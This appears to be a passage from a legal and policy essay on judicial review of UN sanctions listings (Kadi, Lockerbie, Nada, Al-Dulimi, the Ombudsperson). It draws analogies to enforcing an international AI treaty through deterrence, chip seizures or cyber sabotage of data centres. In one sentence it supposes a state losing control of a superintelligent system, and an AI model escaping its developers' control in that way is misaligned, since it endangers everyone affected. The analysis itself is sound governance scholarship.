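The Commission stretched this idea in the preamble to its 2008 regulation, where it cited the preventive nature of the freeze as a reason for applying it retroactively from May 2002. A regulation adopted in 2008 could not prevent payments made before then. The Commission also gave a better reason, that businesses had relied on the annulled regulation and needed protection.

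### Intelligence that states will not share

Governments usually send the Committee their statements of case in confidence. The appellants argued that disclosure could let other people learn what the intelligence services knew and so evade the measures. They added that the EU institutions could hardly disclose a file that another state had given to the Committee. If European judges insist on evidence, the state with the best intelligence may prefer to let a listing fail in Europe, or may stop proposing names.

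Mr Kadi replied that the Commission had never asked the Committee for the evidence. He also noted that UN bodies accept that the narrative summary, which the Commission had relied on to renew the freeze, is not meant to serve as evidence.

The Commission also argued that the General Court had taken too little account of Kadi's parallel lawsuit in the United States, which the Commission saw as an answer to his complaint that he had no judicial protection. Kadi replied that the American case concerned a different list, with different grounds. The case does show that a government may let a judge see classified material, since the Washington court that upheld his American listing had some before it. But governments resist showing such material to foreign judges, whose staff they have not vetted and whose rules they do not control. Special procedures for closed evidence can reduce the risk of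 disclosure but not remove it.

I find the argument about intelligence convincing as a reason not to give the accused the whole file.

 It does not explain why no independent person should see the file at all.

### Delay

The Court of Justice allowed a first listing to come before disclosure because a hearing before the freeze would give the suspect time to empty the account. A warning before a renewal does not carry this risk, because the money is already frozen.

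So the argument justifies acting first, but not refusing to review the case afterwards. Mr Kadi's lawsuits never interrupted the freeze, even when he won, so the delay harmed only him. An irreversible measure, such as bombing a building, would be different because a successful appeal could not undo the damage.

### Lockerbie and the limits of the world court

The European courts had no authority over the Security Council. If any court has that authority, it is the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, but only states can be parties to its cases, so Mr Kadi could not have sued there. In a 1971 advisory opinion on Namibia, the court said that it "does not possess powers of judicial review or appeal" over the decisions of the UN organs concerned, although it then considered objections to those decisions.

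This view came closest to a direct test in 1992. A bomb had destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over the Scottish town of Lockerbie in December 1988, killing 270 people, and the United States and the United Kingdom demanded that Libya surrender two suspects. Libya relied on the 1971 Montreal Convention on crimes against aircraft, which lets a state either extradite a suspect or submit the case to its own prosecutors. On 3 March 1992 Libya sued both governments and asked for interim orders to stop them from coercing it.

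The hearings ended on 28 March. Three days later the Security Council adopted Resolution 748 under Chapter VII by ten votes to none, with five abstentions. The resolution required Libya to comply with the demands and imposed sanctions from 15 April if it did not. On 14 April the court refused Libya's request by eleven votes to five. It reasoned that Article 25 obliged Libya to carry out the resolution and that, under Article 103, this duty prevailed over the Montreal Convention. It concluded that an interim order should not now protect any rights Libya had before the resolution.

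Those who oppose appeals can fairly cite the orders, since a Security Council resolution overtook a pending lawsuit in two weeks. But the court said that its view was provisional and that it was not deciding the resolution's definitive legal effect. Judge Mohamed Shahabuddeen, who voted with the majority, asked in his separate opinion whether the Security Council's powers have limits, and which body, if not the Security Council, could say what they are. In 1998 the court held that it could hear Libya's case because Libya had sued before the resolution was adopted, but it never answered Shahabuddeen's questions. Libya handed over the suspects in 1999 for trial by Scottish judges in the Netherlands, and the parties dropped the cases in 2003.

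The two governments that Libya was suing had voted for the resolution that defeated its request. Under Article 27, a party to a dispute must abstain from Security Council votes on peaceful settlement, but not from votes on Chapter VII measures.

Even a body that no court can overrule may have reasons to limit itself. Hovell's *Kadi*, a note on the whole litigation, opens with a remark she attributes to the French jurist Jean Bodin, that the law does not force a king to bind himself by rules but a king with "an iota of political sense" will do so anyway. The Security Council may have such a reason, because it has no bank or police force and relies on governments that answer to their own courts.

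### Deterrence without a tribunal

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), an influential proposal for AI, includes neither an enforcement body nor an appeal process. It describes a system in which states deter one another by threatening to disable each other's AI projects. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI when the paper appeared.

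They are concerned with superintelligence, which they define as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. If one state races to build it and loses control of the system, every other state is in danger. If it keeps control, it may become strong enough to dominate them. Its rivals therefore have a reason to disable the project before it succeeds, and the authors think they could, because large data centres are hard to protect. A state that understands this will not try to build superintelligence. The authors call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy, and claim that it already describes relations between the AI superpowers.

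Under this arrangement, a state can expect to lose its project if "*any* rival believes it poses an unacceptable risk", and no one has to prove anything. The authors see it as an advantage that this doesn't require long treaty negotiations. They expect a treaty with no threat of force behind it to fail, since each side would suspect the other of working in secret.

The arguments from prevention, secrecy and delay carry over from the sanctions cases, and are stronger if the danger is as great as the authors believe. The argument for one binding rule does not, because in 2013 the Council of the EU was defending a decision that fifteen states had taken together and that bound everyone. In the AI case, each rival applies its own threshold, so a project that Washington considers harmless could be intolerable to Beijing, and a developer would have no common rule to follow.

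To reduce this uncertainty, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to say in advance how they would respond, and to use the threat as leverage to demand inspections, so that nobody attacks a data centre that merely runs consumer services. They also suggest that AI systems might one day inspect a site and report only whether it complies, without revealing its code. Inspection would at least let an innocent state show its innocence, but the rival that accused it would also judge the evidence.

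Accuracy matters to the rival too, because a threat deters only if a state that complies is safe. A government that expects an attack whatever it does may as well continue. An independent finding could therefore make deterrence work better. Supporters of the scheme can answer that nuclear powers already have a strong incentive not to attack one another by mistake, but that incentive protects a state that can retaliate, not a small country or a company based in one. By contrast, the MIRI draft agreement would at least place disabling measures under a treaty.

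### The June 2025 strikes on Iran

Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 without Security Council authorisation. Unlike most suspected AI projects, Iran's programme was already under international inspection, so the inspectors' findings can be compared with the attackers' claims.

At the end of May, the inspectors' agency, the International Atomic Energy Agency, reported to its member states that Iran had 408.6 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent. Ordinary power reactors use fuel enriched to about 5 per cent, and weapons typically need about 90 per cent. The agency also concluded that Iran had used undeclared nuclear material at three sites, as part of a structured programme that lasted until the early 2000s. It had no credible indications that such a programme was still running.

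On 12 June the agency's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, by nineteen votes to three with eleven abstentions. The board did not yet refer the matter to the Security Council. Israel began bombing the next day, and the United States struck the sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 22 June.

Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said Iran could have a nuclear weapon within a year, perhaps within months. Rafael Grossi, the head of the agency, said during the war that his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build one. In March the US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, had told Congress that American agencies believed Iran was not building a weapon, and in June President Trump said she was wrong. The board had therefore established a breach of the inspection rules, but not the threat the attackers gave as their reason. But the agency had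 been asking Iran about the undeclared sites since 2019, which supports the complaint that international procedures are slow.

States disagreed about whether the attacks were lawful. Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and many governments extend it to an attack that is about to happen. Israel described its action as pre-emptive, and the United States told the Security Council it had acted in collective self-defence. The G7 governments affirmed Israel's right to defend itself. Russia and China condemned the strikes as violations of the Charter. President Macron of France shared the aim of keeping Iran from getting a nuclear weapon but said the American strikes had no legal basis. Mark Rutte, NATO's secretary general, denied that they broke international law.

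The Security Council met in 2025 but never ruled on the question, and the United States, a permanent member that had taken part in the attack, could have vetoed any resolution that did. The legal rule was the same in 1981, when the Council unanimously condemned Israel's bombing of a reactor in Iraq, with the United States voting in favour.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of force to open sites to inspection, but the attacks on Iran closed sites there. Early in July Iran suspended cooperation with the agency, and the inspectors left the country. In September the agency estimated that Iran had held 440.9 kilograms of the 60 per cent uranium when the attacks began, and said it could no longer verify the stock.

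## The view that outside courts should review enforcement

Supporters of outside review hold that a body such as the 1267 Committee cannot fairly judge its own accusations. A judge in London or Ottawa had no part in the listings and could give orders to the government that had frozen a listed person's money or closed the border to them.

Between 2008 and 2016, people on UN sanctions lists took this argument to a UN human rights body, to courts in Canada and the United Kingdom, and to the European Court of Human Rights. The Court of Justice had annulled an EU regulation in Mr Kadi's case, but none of these bodies had that power, so each had to find another way to provide relief.

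### Equivalent protection

Most supporters of outside review accept a conditional rule, under which a court defers to an international body as long as the body protects rights about as well as the court would, and resumes its own review if it does not. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court developed this rule in two judgments known as *Solange*, German for "as long as".

The 1974 judgment concerned a trading company that had paid a deposit for a licence to export maize and lost part of it when it exported less than it had promised. The company claimed that the European deposit rule violated the German constitution. The German court held that it could test European law against the constitution as long as the European Community had no catalogue of rights that was adopted by a parliament and adequate compared with Germany's. It then tested the rule and found no violation, so the company lost.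 Italy's constitutional court had given a similar warning in 1973.

On the usual account, which Isiksel summarises, the European Court of Justice began to recognise fundamental rights because it feared a rebellion by these national courts, and it spent the following decade assuring them that it would apply those rights strictly. In 1986 the German court reversed its condition, saying it would no longer review European legislation as long as the European courts generally ensured protection "substantially similar" to Germany's. Supporters of outside review like this history because, in this account, the threat of review prompted the institution to improve and the national court then withdrew.

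The European Court of Human Rights adopted a similar test in 2005, in *Bosphorus v. Ireland*. In 1993 Irish officials had impounded an aircraft that a Turkish company was leasing from the Yugoslav national airline, acting under an EU regulation that carried out UN sanctions against Yugoslavia. The court held that a state is responsible for what its officials do, even when an international duty leaves them no choice. But if the organisation that imposed the duty protects rights in a way comparable to the European Convention on Human Rights, including some way to enforce them, the court presumes that the state has respected the Convention. An applicant can rebut the presumption by showing that the protection in their own case was "manifestly deficient". The presumption does not apply if the state had a choice.

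The Turkish company lost because the EU had courts that could hear such complaints. The judges treated the EU regulation, rather than the Security Council resolution behind it, as the legal basis for the seizure, so they did not have to ask whether the UN offered comparable protection. The 1267 Committee in its early form would surely have failed a test of comparable protection.

### Belgium, Canada and the United Kingdom

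Nabil Sayadi and Patricia Vinck, a Belgian couple, had been listed at their own government's prompting.

According to the European Court of Human Rights in *Nada v. Switzerland* (2012), Belgium opened a criminal investigation into Nabil Sayadi and Patricia Vinck in September 2002 and gave the UN's 1267 Committee the information it used to list them in January 2003. In 2005 a Brussels court ordered the government to urgently request their removal from the list. The government did so without success, and the criminal case was dismissed.

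The couple complained to the Human Rights Committee, the independent experts who monitor the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. In October 2008 the Committee found that Belgium had violated their freedom of movement and unlawfully attacked their reputation. Belgium could not take them off the list, but it was responsible for their listing because it had submitted their names before hearing them. The Committee told Belgium to compensate them and do all it could to get them delisted.

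The experts rejected the couple's complaint that they had had no access to a court. They considered the Brussels order an effective remedy "within the limits of the jurisdiction of the State party". This was generous to Belgium, since the order could only lead to a request, which the 1267 Committee was free to refuse. The Committee removed the couple from its list in July 2009. The experts' findings may have helped, but Belgium had been asking for the removal for years, and such findings do not bind states as a court judgment does.

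Abousfian Abdelrazik, a citizen of Canada and Sudan, went to court to get home to Canada. He had travelled to Sudan in 2003 to see his sick mother, and the Sudanese authorities detained him twice. The 1267 Committee listed him in 2006, and from April 2008 he lived in the Canadian embassy in Khartoum, fearing detention and torture if he left. The Canadian government refused him an emergency passport and argued that the UN travel ban prevented his return.

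On 4 June 2009 Justice Russel Zinn of Canada's Federal Court held that the government had violated Abdelrazik's constitutional right to enter his own country. Since the travel ban exempts a state's own nationals, Zinn could order his return without defying the Security Council. He called the listing system "a denial of basic legal remedies" and found it frightening that a citizen could be on the list "based only on suspicion". Abdelrazik flew home that month, but Canada had to keep his money frozen until the Committee removed him from the list in November 2011.

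In the United Kingdom, ministers had introduced asset freezes by executive order under the United Nations Act 1946, which lets the government carry out Security Council measures without a debate in Parliament. In *Ahmed v HM Treasury*, decided on 27 January 2010, the Supreme Court held that the general words of the Act did not authorise such severe restrictions. Lord Hope, the court's deputy president, wrote that "the safety of the people is not the supreme law", even in the face of terrorism.

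The judges quashed all of one order, which carried out the 2001 resolution that lets states choose their own targets. They quashed the order on the 1267 list only to the extent that it denied people an effective remedy. Lord Hope explained the problem through a man the judgment calls G. G could ask a British court to review the Treasury's decision to freeze his assets, but the Treasury would reply that he was on the UN list, which no court could review.

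The appellants' victory did little to restore access to their bank accounts. Two weeks later Parliament passed an emergency law that kept the freezes under the 2001 resolution in force. The EU regulation at issue in *Kadi* still bound British banks with respect to the 1267 list. The United Kingdom itself had asked the Committee in June 2009 to remove another appellant, whom the judgment calls HAY, but several other states had not agreed.

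HAY (Hani El Sayyed Elsebai Yusef) later sued the European Commission for failing to review his listing properly. The General Court ruled in his favour in March 2014, in a judgment that the European Court of Human Rights quotes in *Al-Dulimi and Montana Management Inc. v. Switzerland* (2016). More than four years after the Court of Justice had ruled for Mr Kadi, the Commission still regarded itself as strictly bound by the 1267 Committee's findings, and the General Court described the Commission's review of Yusef's case as "formal and artificial in nature".

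### Nada and Al-Dulimi at Strasbourg

From October 2003, Mr Nada was in practice confined to Campione d'Italia, the Italian enclave in Switzerland. The canton of Ticino revoked his border permit after UN monitors noted that he was moving fairly freely between the two countries. In March 2004 Swiss officials refused to let him cross for medical treatment and to see his lawyers. They later offered exemptions of one day and two days, but he was in his mid-seventies and did not use them because he considered them too short for the journeys.

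Switzerland's highest court, the Federal Court, dismissed his appeal in November 2007. It accepted that his situation amounted to house arrest and that he had no effective remedy. But it held that Switzerland could not take him off its own list while he was on the UN's, unless the Security Council had violated a peremptory norm, and it did not count the right to a fair trial as one. It also said that Switzerland should grant every exemption the UN rules allowed, and could send the Committee the results of its closed investigation.

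In September 2012 the European Court of Human Rights ruled unanimously for Mr Nada. It held Switzerland responsible for the travel ban because a Swiss ordinance had imposed it and Swiss officials had refused the exemptions. France had argued that the ban was the UN's act, but the court replied that the resolutions required states "to act in their own names".

The court then considered whether Switzerland had a choice. It normally presumes that the Security Council does not intend to make states violate human rights, unless a resolution uses clear and explicit language. The resolution on the travel ban was clear, but the court found that Switzerland had some latitude in applying it, "admittedly limited but nevertheless real", and had not used it to take account of Mr Nada's age, his health and the unusual location of his home. Switzerland had also waited until September 2009 to tell the Committee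 that its prosecutors had closed their investigation in May 2005. The court found violations of his right to private and family life and of his right to an effective remedy, but held that he had not been deprived of his liberty. It avoided deciding whether the UN Charter outranks the Convention.

Three of the judges agreed with the result but found no such latitude in the resolutions. In their view, Switzerland had to enforce the ban but also do whatever else it could to reduce the harm, such as passing on its findings or encouraging Italy to apply for delisting sooner. Their reasoning is more convincing because it does not depend on reading flexibility into a strict text.

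The judgment came three years after the Committee delisted Mr Nada. In July 2009 the United States, which had proposed listing him, asked the Committee to remove him, and that request probably mattered more than the Swiss letter that followed in September. He had claimed no damages, and the court awarded him 30,000 euros for legal costs.

Khalaf Al-Dulimi's case was harder, because the Security Council had given Switzerland less discretion. According to the Council, he had been head of finance for Saddam Hussein's secret services. After the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Resolution 1483 required states to freeze the assets of senior officials of the former regime and transfer them to a development fund for Iraq. A separate sanctions committee listed Al-Dulimi and a Panamanian company he managed, Montana Management, in April 2004. In November 2006 the Swiss government ordered the confiscation of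 almost 270 million Swiss francs held in their names in Geneva. The Federal Court checked only that their names were on the list and that the assets were theirs.

In 2013 a seven-judge chamber at Strasbourg applied the *Bosphorus* test to the UN. It found that the UN's delisting procedure did not offer equivalent protection and that the Swiss courts had done nothing to make up for it. Switzerland asked for a rehearing before the Grand Chamber, the court's largest panel, and lost again in June 2016 by fifteen votes to two, as the Human Rights Law Centre's *ECHR finding that UN sanctions in Switzerland incompatible with international human rights* reports.

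The Grand Chamber instead found nothing in the resolution that explicitly prevented Swiss courts from checking the confiscation against human rights standards, so there was no conflict of duties to resolve and no need for the *Bosphorus* test. According to European Sanctions' *ECHR says Switzerland sanctions violated right to fair hearing* (2016), the Grand Chamber held that the Swiss authorities had to ensure that the listings were not arbitrary before acting on them. This is much less demanding than the Court of Justice's 2013 requirement that a listing rest on solid facts. The applicants won a right to be heard, but the Grand Chamber rejected their claim for damages, so they did not recover their money.

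### Objections

Governments object most strongly to being caught between two legal duties. Switzerland told the Grand Chamber that even if its own judges decided Al-Dulimi did not belong on the list, it would still have to confiscate his assets. It described itself as a sort of agent of the UN, and warned that states facing contradictory obligations might take both less seriously. The United Kingdom argued that hearings in each country could produce different results for the same person.

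The applicants replied that there was no conflict, because the UN Charter itself calls for respect for human rights. The Grand Chamber largely accepted this in its reading of the resolution, which made that reading somewhat less plausible. In a dissent reproduced by the legal research service Lexploria, Judge Angelika Nussberger thought that this way of reading resolutions was arguable in *Nada* but in Al-Dulimi's case "goes beyond what is acceptable". The Security Council could also rule out such a reading by adding a sentence that forbids national courts to examine the merits. The court would then have to decide whether obligations under the Charter outrank those under the European Convention on Human Rights, which it has so far avoided doing.

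Isiksel considers *Kadi* an act of civil disobedience, in which a court refuses to follow a measure because the Security Council has misapplied the international order's own founding principles. On this view a court may admit the conflict and still be loyal to the system. But unlike a protester, who usually accepts the penalty, a court that disobeys leaves its government to deal with the breach. In practice governments have not had to, because none of the rulings from Belgium to Al-Dulimi forced a state to release a person's money while that person remained listed.

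The protection is also uneven. Canada's constitution guaranteed Mr Abdelrazik entry to his own country, and a judge was willing to enforce it. A listed person in Sudan without Canadian citizenship would have had no such guarantee to enforce. Even within Europe, Switzerland has not ratified the protocol to the European Convention that protects property, so Al-Dulimi had to argue about access to a court instead. The gap would be wider for AI, because the United States and China hold much of the world's advanced computing power, and neither is a party to the Convention or lets individuals complain to the Human Rights Committee. Supporters of outside review can reply that unequal protection is better than none, and that an institution improves its procedure for everyone when it changes it to satisfy the strictest courts.

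The most practical objection is that winning in court does not take a person off the UN list. Mr Abdelrazik got home but could not use his money, and HAY won in two courts but stayed on the list. A national judge can only reduce the effects within one country. That may still matter a great deal to the person, and it gives governments a reason to press for reform. Switzerland began working with Sweden and Germany on fairer procedures in 2005. In 2008, with three more countries, it proposed a panel of independent experts to advise on delisting, and the Security Council created the Ombudsperson in December 2009. That effort began before any of these courts had ruled for a listed person, so the judgments cannot have started it, though they probably strengthened it.

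### Who is responsible for force under a UN mandate

In each of these cases, a national authority had done something a court could examine. Belgium submitted two names for the UN sanctions list, Canada withheld a passport, the British Treasury issued orders, and Swiss officials closed a border and confiscated bank deposits. If an international body disabled a data centre itself, there would be no national measure for a court to annul, and the person affected would first have to establish whose act it was.

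The European Court of Human Rights faced that question after the Kosovo war. In March 2000 some boys in the town of Mitrovica found unexploded cluster bombs from NATO's air campaign. One killed Gadaf Behrami and badly injured his brother. Their father blamed the French troops in charge of the area for failing to mark or clear the site. In a related case, Ruzhdi Saramati complained that commanders of the NATO-led force, KFOR, had detained him for months without a proper hearing. The Security Council had authorised KFOR and set up a civilian administration, UNMIK, which was responsible for clearing bombs.

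In May 2007 the court declared both complaints inadmissible. It found that the Security Council had kept "ultimate authority and control" over the operation, although NATO gave the day-to-day orders. It therefore attributed the conduct of KFOR and UNMIK to the UN, which is not a party to the Convention, so nobody had to answer the complaints in Strasbourg. Critics objected that the Security Council had authorised KFOR but did not run it.

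*Al-Jedda v. the United Kingdom*, decided in July 2011, reached the opposite result. British forces in Iraq had held Hilal Al-Jedda in Basra for more than three years without charge. The government argued that the detention was the UN's act because British troops were acting under a Security Council resolution. The court disagreed because the United States and the United Kingdom had invaded before the Security Council authorised their presence, they kept command of their own forces, and the UN had neither effective control nor ultimate authority over the detention. The resolution did not mention internment without trial, so the court presumed that the Security Council had not required it, and found that the United Kingdom had violated Al-Jedda's right to liberty.

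The two rulings are hard to reconcile fully, but they suggest that a UN mandate alone does not make a state's act the UN's, and that the case against the state weakens as the international body plans and directs more of the operation. In 2013 the Dutch Supreme Court held that the same act can be attributed to both the state and the UN. It found the Netherlands responsible for the conduct of peacekeepers who had made Bosnian Muslim men leave the UN compound at Srebrenica in 1995.

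### A seizure of chips through national law

Suppose a treaty body concludes that a company near Frankfurt is hiding several thousand advanced chips, and instructs its member states to seize them. A German ministry then orders the seizure under a statute that implements the treaty. The case would closely resemble Al-Dulimi's. The company could challenge the order in a German administrative court and, if it lost, go to the Federal Constitutional Court and then to Strasbourg. If the EU had named the company in a regulation, the company could also ask the General Court in Luxembourg to annul the regulation.

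The company would not have to be German, because the court's jurisdiction depends on where the property is and who seizes it. Montana Management was registered in Panama, but the European Court of Human Rights could hear its complaint because Switzerland had seized its money in Geneva.

A treaty body outside the UN would also have a weaker claim to deference than the Security Council. In Al-Dulimi's case, Switzerland and France argued that the equivalent-protection test could not apply to the UN because of Article 103 of the Charter. A separate AI treaty could not rely on Article 103, so by those governments' reasoning, judges could ask whether the AI body offers comparable protection. If it has no independent tribunal, they could review the seizure themselves.

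If the same chips were seized in Shanghai, the owner would find them harder to recover. Chinese law lets companies sue over administrative seizures but excludes acts of state in matters such as defence and foreign affairs, and a court could easily put treaty enforcement in that category. In the United States, a federal court could hear the owner's case, but judges usually defer to the president on national security.

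### A direct cyber operation

Now suppose the treaty body's own staff, rather than Germany acting on its instructions, ruin the equipment in the company's data centre by sending malicious code from the body's headquarters. The act would be attributable to the organisation, as UNMIK's conduct was to the UN in the Kosovo cases, so the European Court of Human Rights could not hear a complaint against it. A national court would probably have to recognise the organisation's legal immunity. Like Mr Kadi, the company could not bring a case before the International Court of Justice.

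If a member state's cyber unit carries out the attack at the body's request, *Al-Jedda* helps the company, because a state that chooses the method and commands the operators can hardly claim that the act is someone else's. But the company would still have to show that it was within that state's jurisdiction, which under the Convention is mainly territorial. In 2001 the Strasbourg court refused to hear relatives of people killed when NATO bombed a television station in Belgrade, because the bombing had not brought the victims within the attacking states' jurisdiction. In a more helpful 2023 ruling, the court held that the United Kingdom had to answer to two people living abroad for intercepting their communications, because the interference took place on British territory. A lawyer could argue that an attack launched from British computers also takes place in Britain, but the damage would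 be in Frankfurt, and no judgment has settled the point.

The company's best chance would be a case against Germany, if German officials had helped the attackers. In 2014 the European Court of Human Rights held Poland responsible for a secret CIA prison on its territory because Polish authorities had known about it and cooperated. A government that gave the attackers access to its networks, or arranged a power failure to help them, would be in a similar position. If Germany had known nothing, it would also be a victim, and could sue the attacking state before the International Court of Justice only if both states had accepted that court's jurisdiction.

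A company can go to court only if it knows it was attacked. The Stuxnet computer worm damaged uranium centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant by changing their speed while operators saw normal readings, and no government has formally admitted responsibility. A person listed by the UN could at least find out about the listing. To give outside courts a role, an AI treaty would have to require a national court order before any operation or make the body disclose the operation afterwards. Requiring a prior order would mean more people knew about the operation in advance.

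## The view that a reviewer inside the institution is enough: the UN Ombudsperson

A judge in Ottawa or Strasbourg could ease the effects of a UN listing in one country but could not end it. The Ombudsperson works inside the UN and reports to the committee that keeps the list, so when a request succeeds, every member state has to lift the sanctions. Mr Kadi was delisted this way in 2012.

Supporters of an inside reviewer argue that governments may show such a person intelligence they would never give a foreign judge, and that a single decision for all states avoids the conflicting results the United Kingdom warned of at Strasbourg. Yves Bot, whose advice the Court of Justice declined to follow in 2013, cited the improved UN procedure as one reason for EU judges to hold back. Critics usually reply that a reviewer who can only make recommendations, and who depends on the institution for a contract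 and a travel budget, is no substitute for a court.

### From the focal point to reverse consensus

The focal point, which the Security Council set up in December 2006 through Resolution 1730, did little more than forward requests for removal from the sanctions list. An official in the UN Secretariat passed each request to the government that had proposed the listing and to the governments of the countries where the person lived and held citizenship. If one of them recommended removal, the Committee considered the request, but a single objection could still block it. If none commented within three months, the official told all the Committee's members, and the request counted as rejected unless a member took it up within another month.

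Resolution 1822 of June 2008, which introduced the public summaries of reasons, also required the Committee to review every name on its list within two years. By the summer of 2010 the Committee had reviewed 488 names and removed 45, some of which belonged to people who had died.

The Security Council created the Ombudsperson in Resolution 1904, in December 2009. The first Ombudsperson, Kimberly Prost, was a Canadian lawyer and former judge at the UN war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. From July 2010 she could collect information from governments, talk to the listed person and report to the Council's sanctions committee. The resolution did not let her recommend an outcome, and one committee member's objection could still keep a name on the list. In February 2011 the Council welcomed her first report and stressed her role in ensuring "fair and clear procedures", according to UN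 News' *Security Council stresses need for due process in Al-Qaida sanctions regime* (2011).

Four months later, in Resolution 1989, the Council gave the Ombudsperson the power to recommend whether a name should stay on the list. If the Ombudsperson recommends keeping a name, it stays. If the Ombudsperson recommends delisting, the sanctions end 60 days after the Committee finishes considering the report, unless all fifteen members agree within that time to keep them, a rule known as reverse consensus. A member that cannot persuade the other fourteen may ask for the question to go to the Security Council, where the veto applies, and the sanctions then continue until the Council decides. According to the United Nations' *Press Conference by Ombudsperson for Security Council Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee*, Prost told reporters that the change was a significant step forward for her office's capacity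 to deliver due process.

Since 2011, silence among the members has worked in favour of anyone the Ombudsperson recommends for delisting, whereas under the earlier procedures it counted against listed people.

In June 2024, the Council renewed the office's mandate until 17 June 2027 through Resolution 2734. Richard Malanjum, then the Ombudsperson, had asked for several changes and got some of them. Petitioners now receive the Ombudsperson's report with only security-sensitive passages removed, instead of a summary. Malanjum (2024), in *Letter dated 27 September 2024 from the Ombudsperson*, called this indispensable to due process. States that supplied information also get the report, even if they are not on the Committee.

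### How far Kadi caused the reforms

Pressure from governments began before Switzerland, Sweden and Germany took up the subject together in 2005. In November 2001 the Committee listed three Swedish citizens of Somali origin who had links to the Al Barakaat network. Sweden raised their case with the United States, and in August 2002 the Committee removed two of them. It adopted its first guidelines on delisting later that year. In September 2005, a few days before the Court of First Instance dismissed Mr Kadi's claim, world leaders meeting at the UN called on the Security Council to ensure fair procedures for putting people on sanctions lists and taking them off. The Council created the focal point fifteen months later. Mr Kadi had by then lost the only judgment in his case, so the case can't have forced the Council to act, although governments knew that he had appealed.

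The later dates fit the litigation more closely. The Council required public summaries in June 2008, five months after Advocate General Maduro had advised the Court of Justice to annul the regulation. It created the Ombudsperson fifteen months after the Court annulled it. The preamble to the resolution creating the office took note of "challenges, both legal and otherwise" to the way states were carrying out the sanctions, so the Council's members plainly had the courts in mind.

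The strongest evidence concerns reverse consensus. In September 2010 the General Court held that the new Ombudsperson did not provide effective judicial protection, partly because delisting still required consensus in the Committee. Nine months later the Council dropped that requirement. Prost's early experience and lobbying by sympathetic states may have led to the same result, but unlike the court, neither Prost nor those states could annul an EU regulation.

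Most likely, the ideas for reform came from states, and the court rulings pushed the Security Council to act on them. After the Court of Justice held in July 2013 that even the improved procedure fell short, the Council made no comparable change. The EU kept freezing the assets of people on the UN list, and by then most of those with the strongest cases could get off it faster than by suing. The 2024 changes came largely from the Ombudsperson's proposals, which Malanjum had described to a group of like-minded states that May.

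### One request from start to finish

Yassine Chekkouri's request, the office's case 107, went through every stage, and the office passed it to the Committee on 23 June 2023. To make a request, a listed person or their lawyer writes to the Ombudsperson and explains why the published reasons are wrong or out of date. The request is free, has no strict form, and does not need a government's support. Someone whose earlier request failed must add new information.

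*Information gathering* lasts four months, and the Ombudsperson can extend it by up to two. The Ombudsperson writes to the Committee's members, the state that proposed the listing, the states where the person lives and holds citizenship, and the Committee's Monitoring Team. If the proposing state does not oppose removal, the Ombudsperson may shorten this stage. In Mr Chekkouri's case it took the full six months and ended on 23 December 2023.

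The *dialogue* stage follows. It lasts two months and can be extended by two more. The Ombudsperson puts the allegations to the petitioner, hears the answers and takes them back to governments. The Ombudsperson normally interviews the petitioner in person, which Malanjum regarded as critical to judging a petitioner's credibility and state of mind. Prost's successors have travelled to petitioners' home countries for these interviews. In one later case, security concerns made direct contact impossible, so Malanjum talked to a relative and a lawyer.

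At the end of this stage the Ombudsperson writes a *comprehensive report*, which sets out and analyses the information and makes a recommendation. Malanjum submitted his report on Mr Chekkouri on 23 April 2024. The UN translates such reports into its six official languages before the Committee considers them, and Malanjum presented this one on 21 June. The Committee removed Mr Chekkouri from the list on 23 August, and Mr Chekkouri received formal notice with the redacted report on 6 September.

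The procedure took fourteen months from acceptance to delisting, and the sanctions applied throughout. That is much faster than the EU courts, which took almost seven years to decide Mr Kadi's first case. Fourteen months is still a long time for someone who has done nothing wrong, particularly since the first six went to asking governments for information that might have existed when they listed him.

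### The test the Ombudsperson applies

At each stage the Ombudsperson asks whether there is enough information to provide a "reasonable and credible basis" for the listing today. This standard is lower than proof in a criminal trial because the sanctions are preventive, which is the same reason the appellants gave in *Kadi*. The standard is probably close to the "sufficiently solid factual basis" that the Court of Justice required in 2013, though nobody has had to apply both standards to the same file.

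The word "today" matters more than the standard of proof, because a person who belonged to Al-Qaida in 2001 and left long ago may deserve removal even if the original listing was right. The Committee delisted Lionel Dumont on 21 February 2025 after such a review. He had served with foreign fighters in Bosnia, and French courts had convicted him over the crimes of a violent gang of robbers in Roubaix in the 1990s. His removal did not undo the conviction. Malanjum explained in his 2024 report that national judgments can be relevant but do not bind him, since a court may have answered a different question by a different standard.

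He also said that the information states supply, read alongside the petitioner's explanations, may not show that the person ever had a link to Al-Qaida or ISIL, the group that calls itself Islamic State. This did not surprise him, because the Committee does not hear from the person when it makes the listing. He did not treat such a finding as a ruling on the original decision. He made no assumption about what the Committee had seen at the time and considered only the information his own inquiry had collected.

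This approach lets a government accept a person's removal from the list without admitting a mistake, and the Ombudsperson does not have to reconstruct what diplomats knew in 2001. But a person whom the Committee listed in error is treated the same as a reformed terrorist. Neither receives an acknowledgement of fault or compensation, and the public cannot tell which of them was listed in error.

Malanjum expected the states that support a listing to defend it with more than the published summary once the petitioner had answered, but they often have not done so. In the two cases that ended between late March and late September 2024, seven states did not reply to his office. Some proposing states sent detailed information, while others sent only their opinion. He found the Monitoring Team's contributions to the four cases then pending "not extensive". Because the test is whether the listing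 has a present basis, a government's failure to answer can help the petitioner, whatever the reason for it.

### Whether the Committee has ever overridden a recommendation

There is no publicly known case in which the Committee has unanimously rejected a recommendation to delist, or in which a member has taken one to the Security Council. The dates of recent decisions are consistent with the recommendation deciding the outcome. The Committee kept petitioners on the list in July 2024, October 2024 and March 2025, each time on the day the Ombudsperson presented the report. Mr Dumont was removed 60 days after the presentation and Mr Chekkouri after 63 days, as expected if the Committee let the period run out without a contrary decision.

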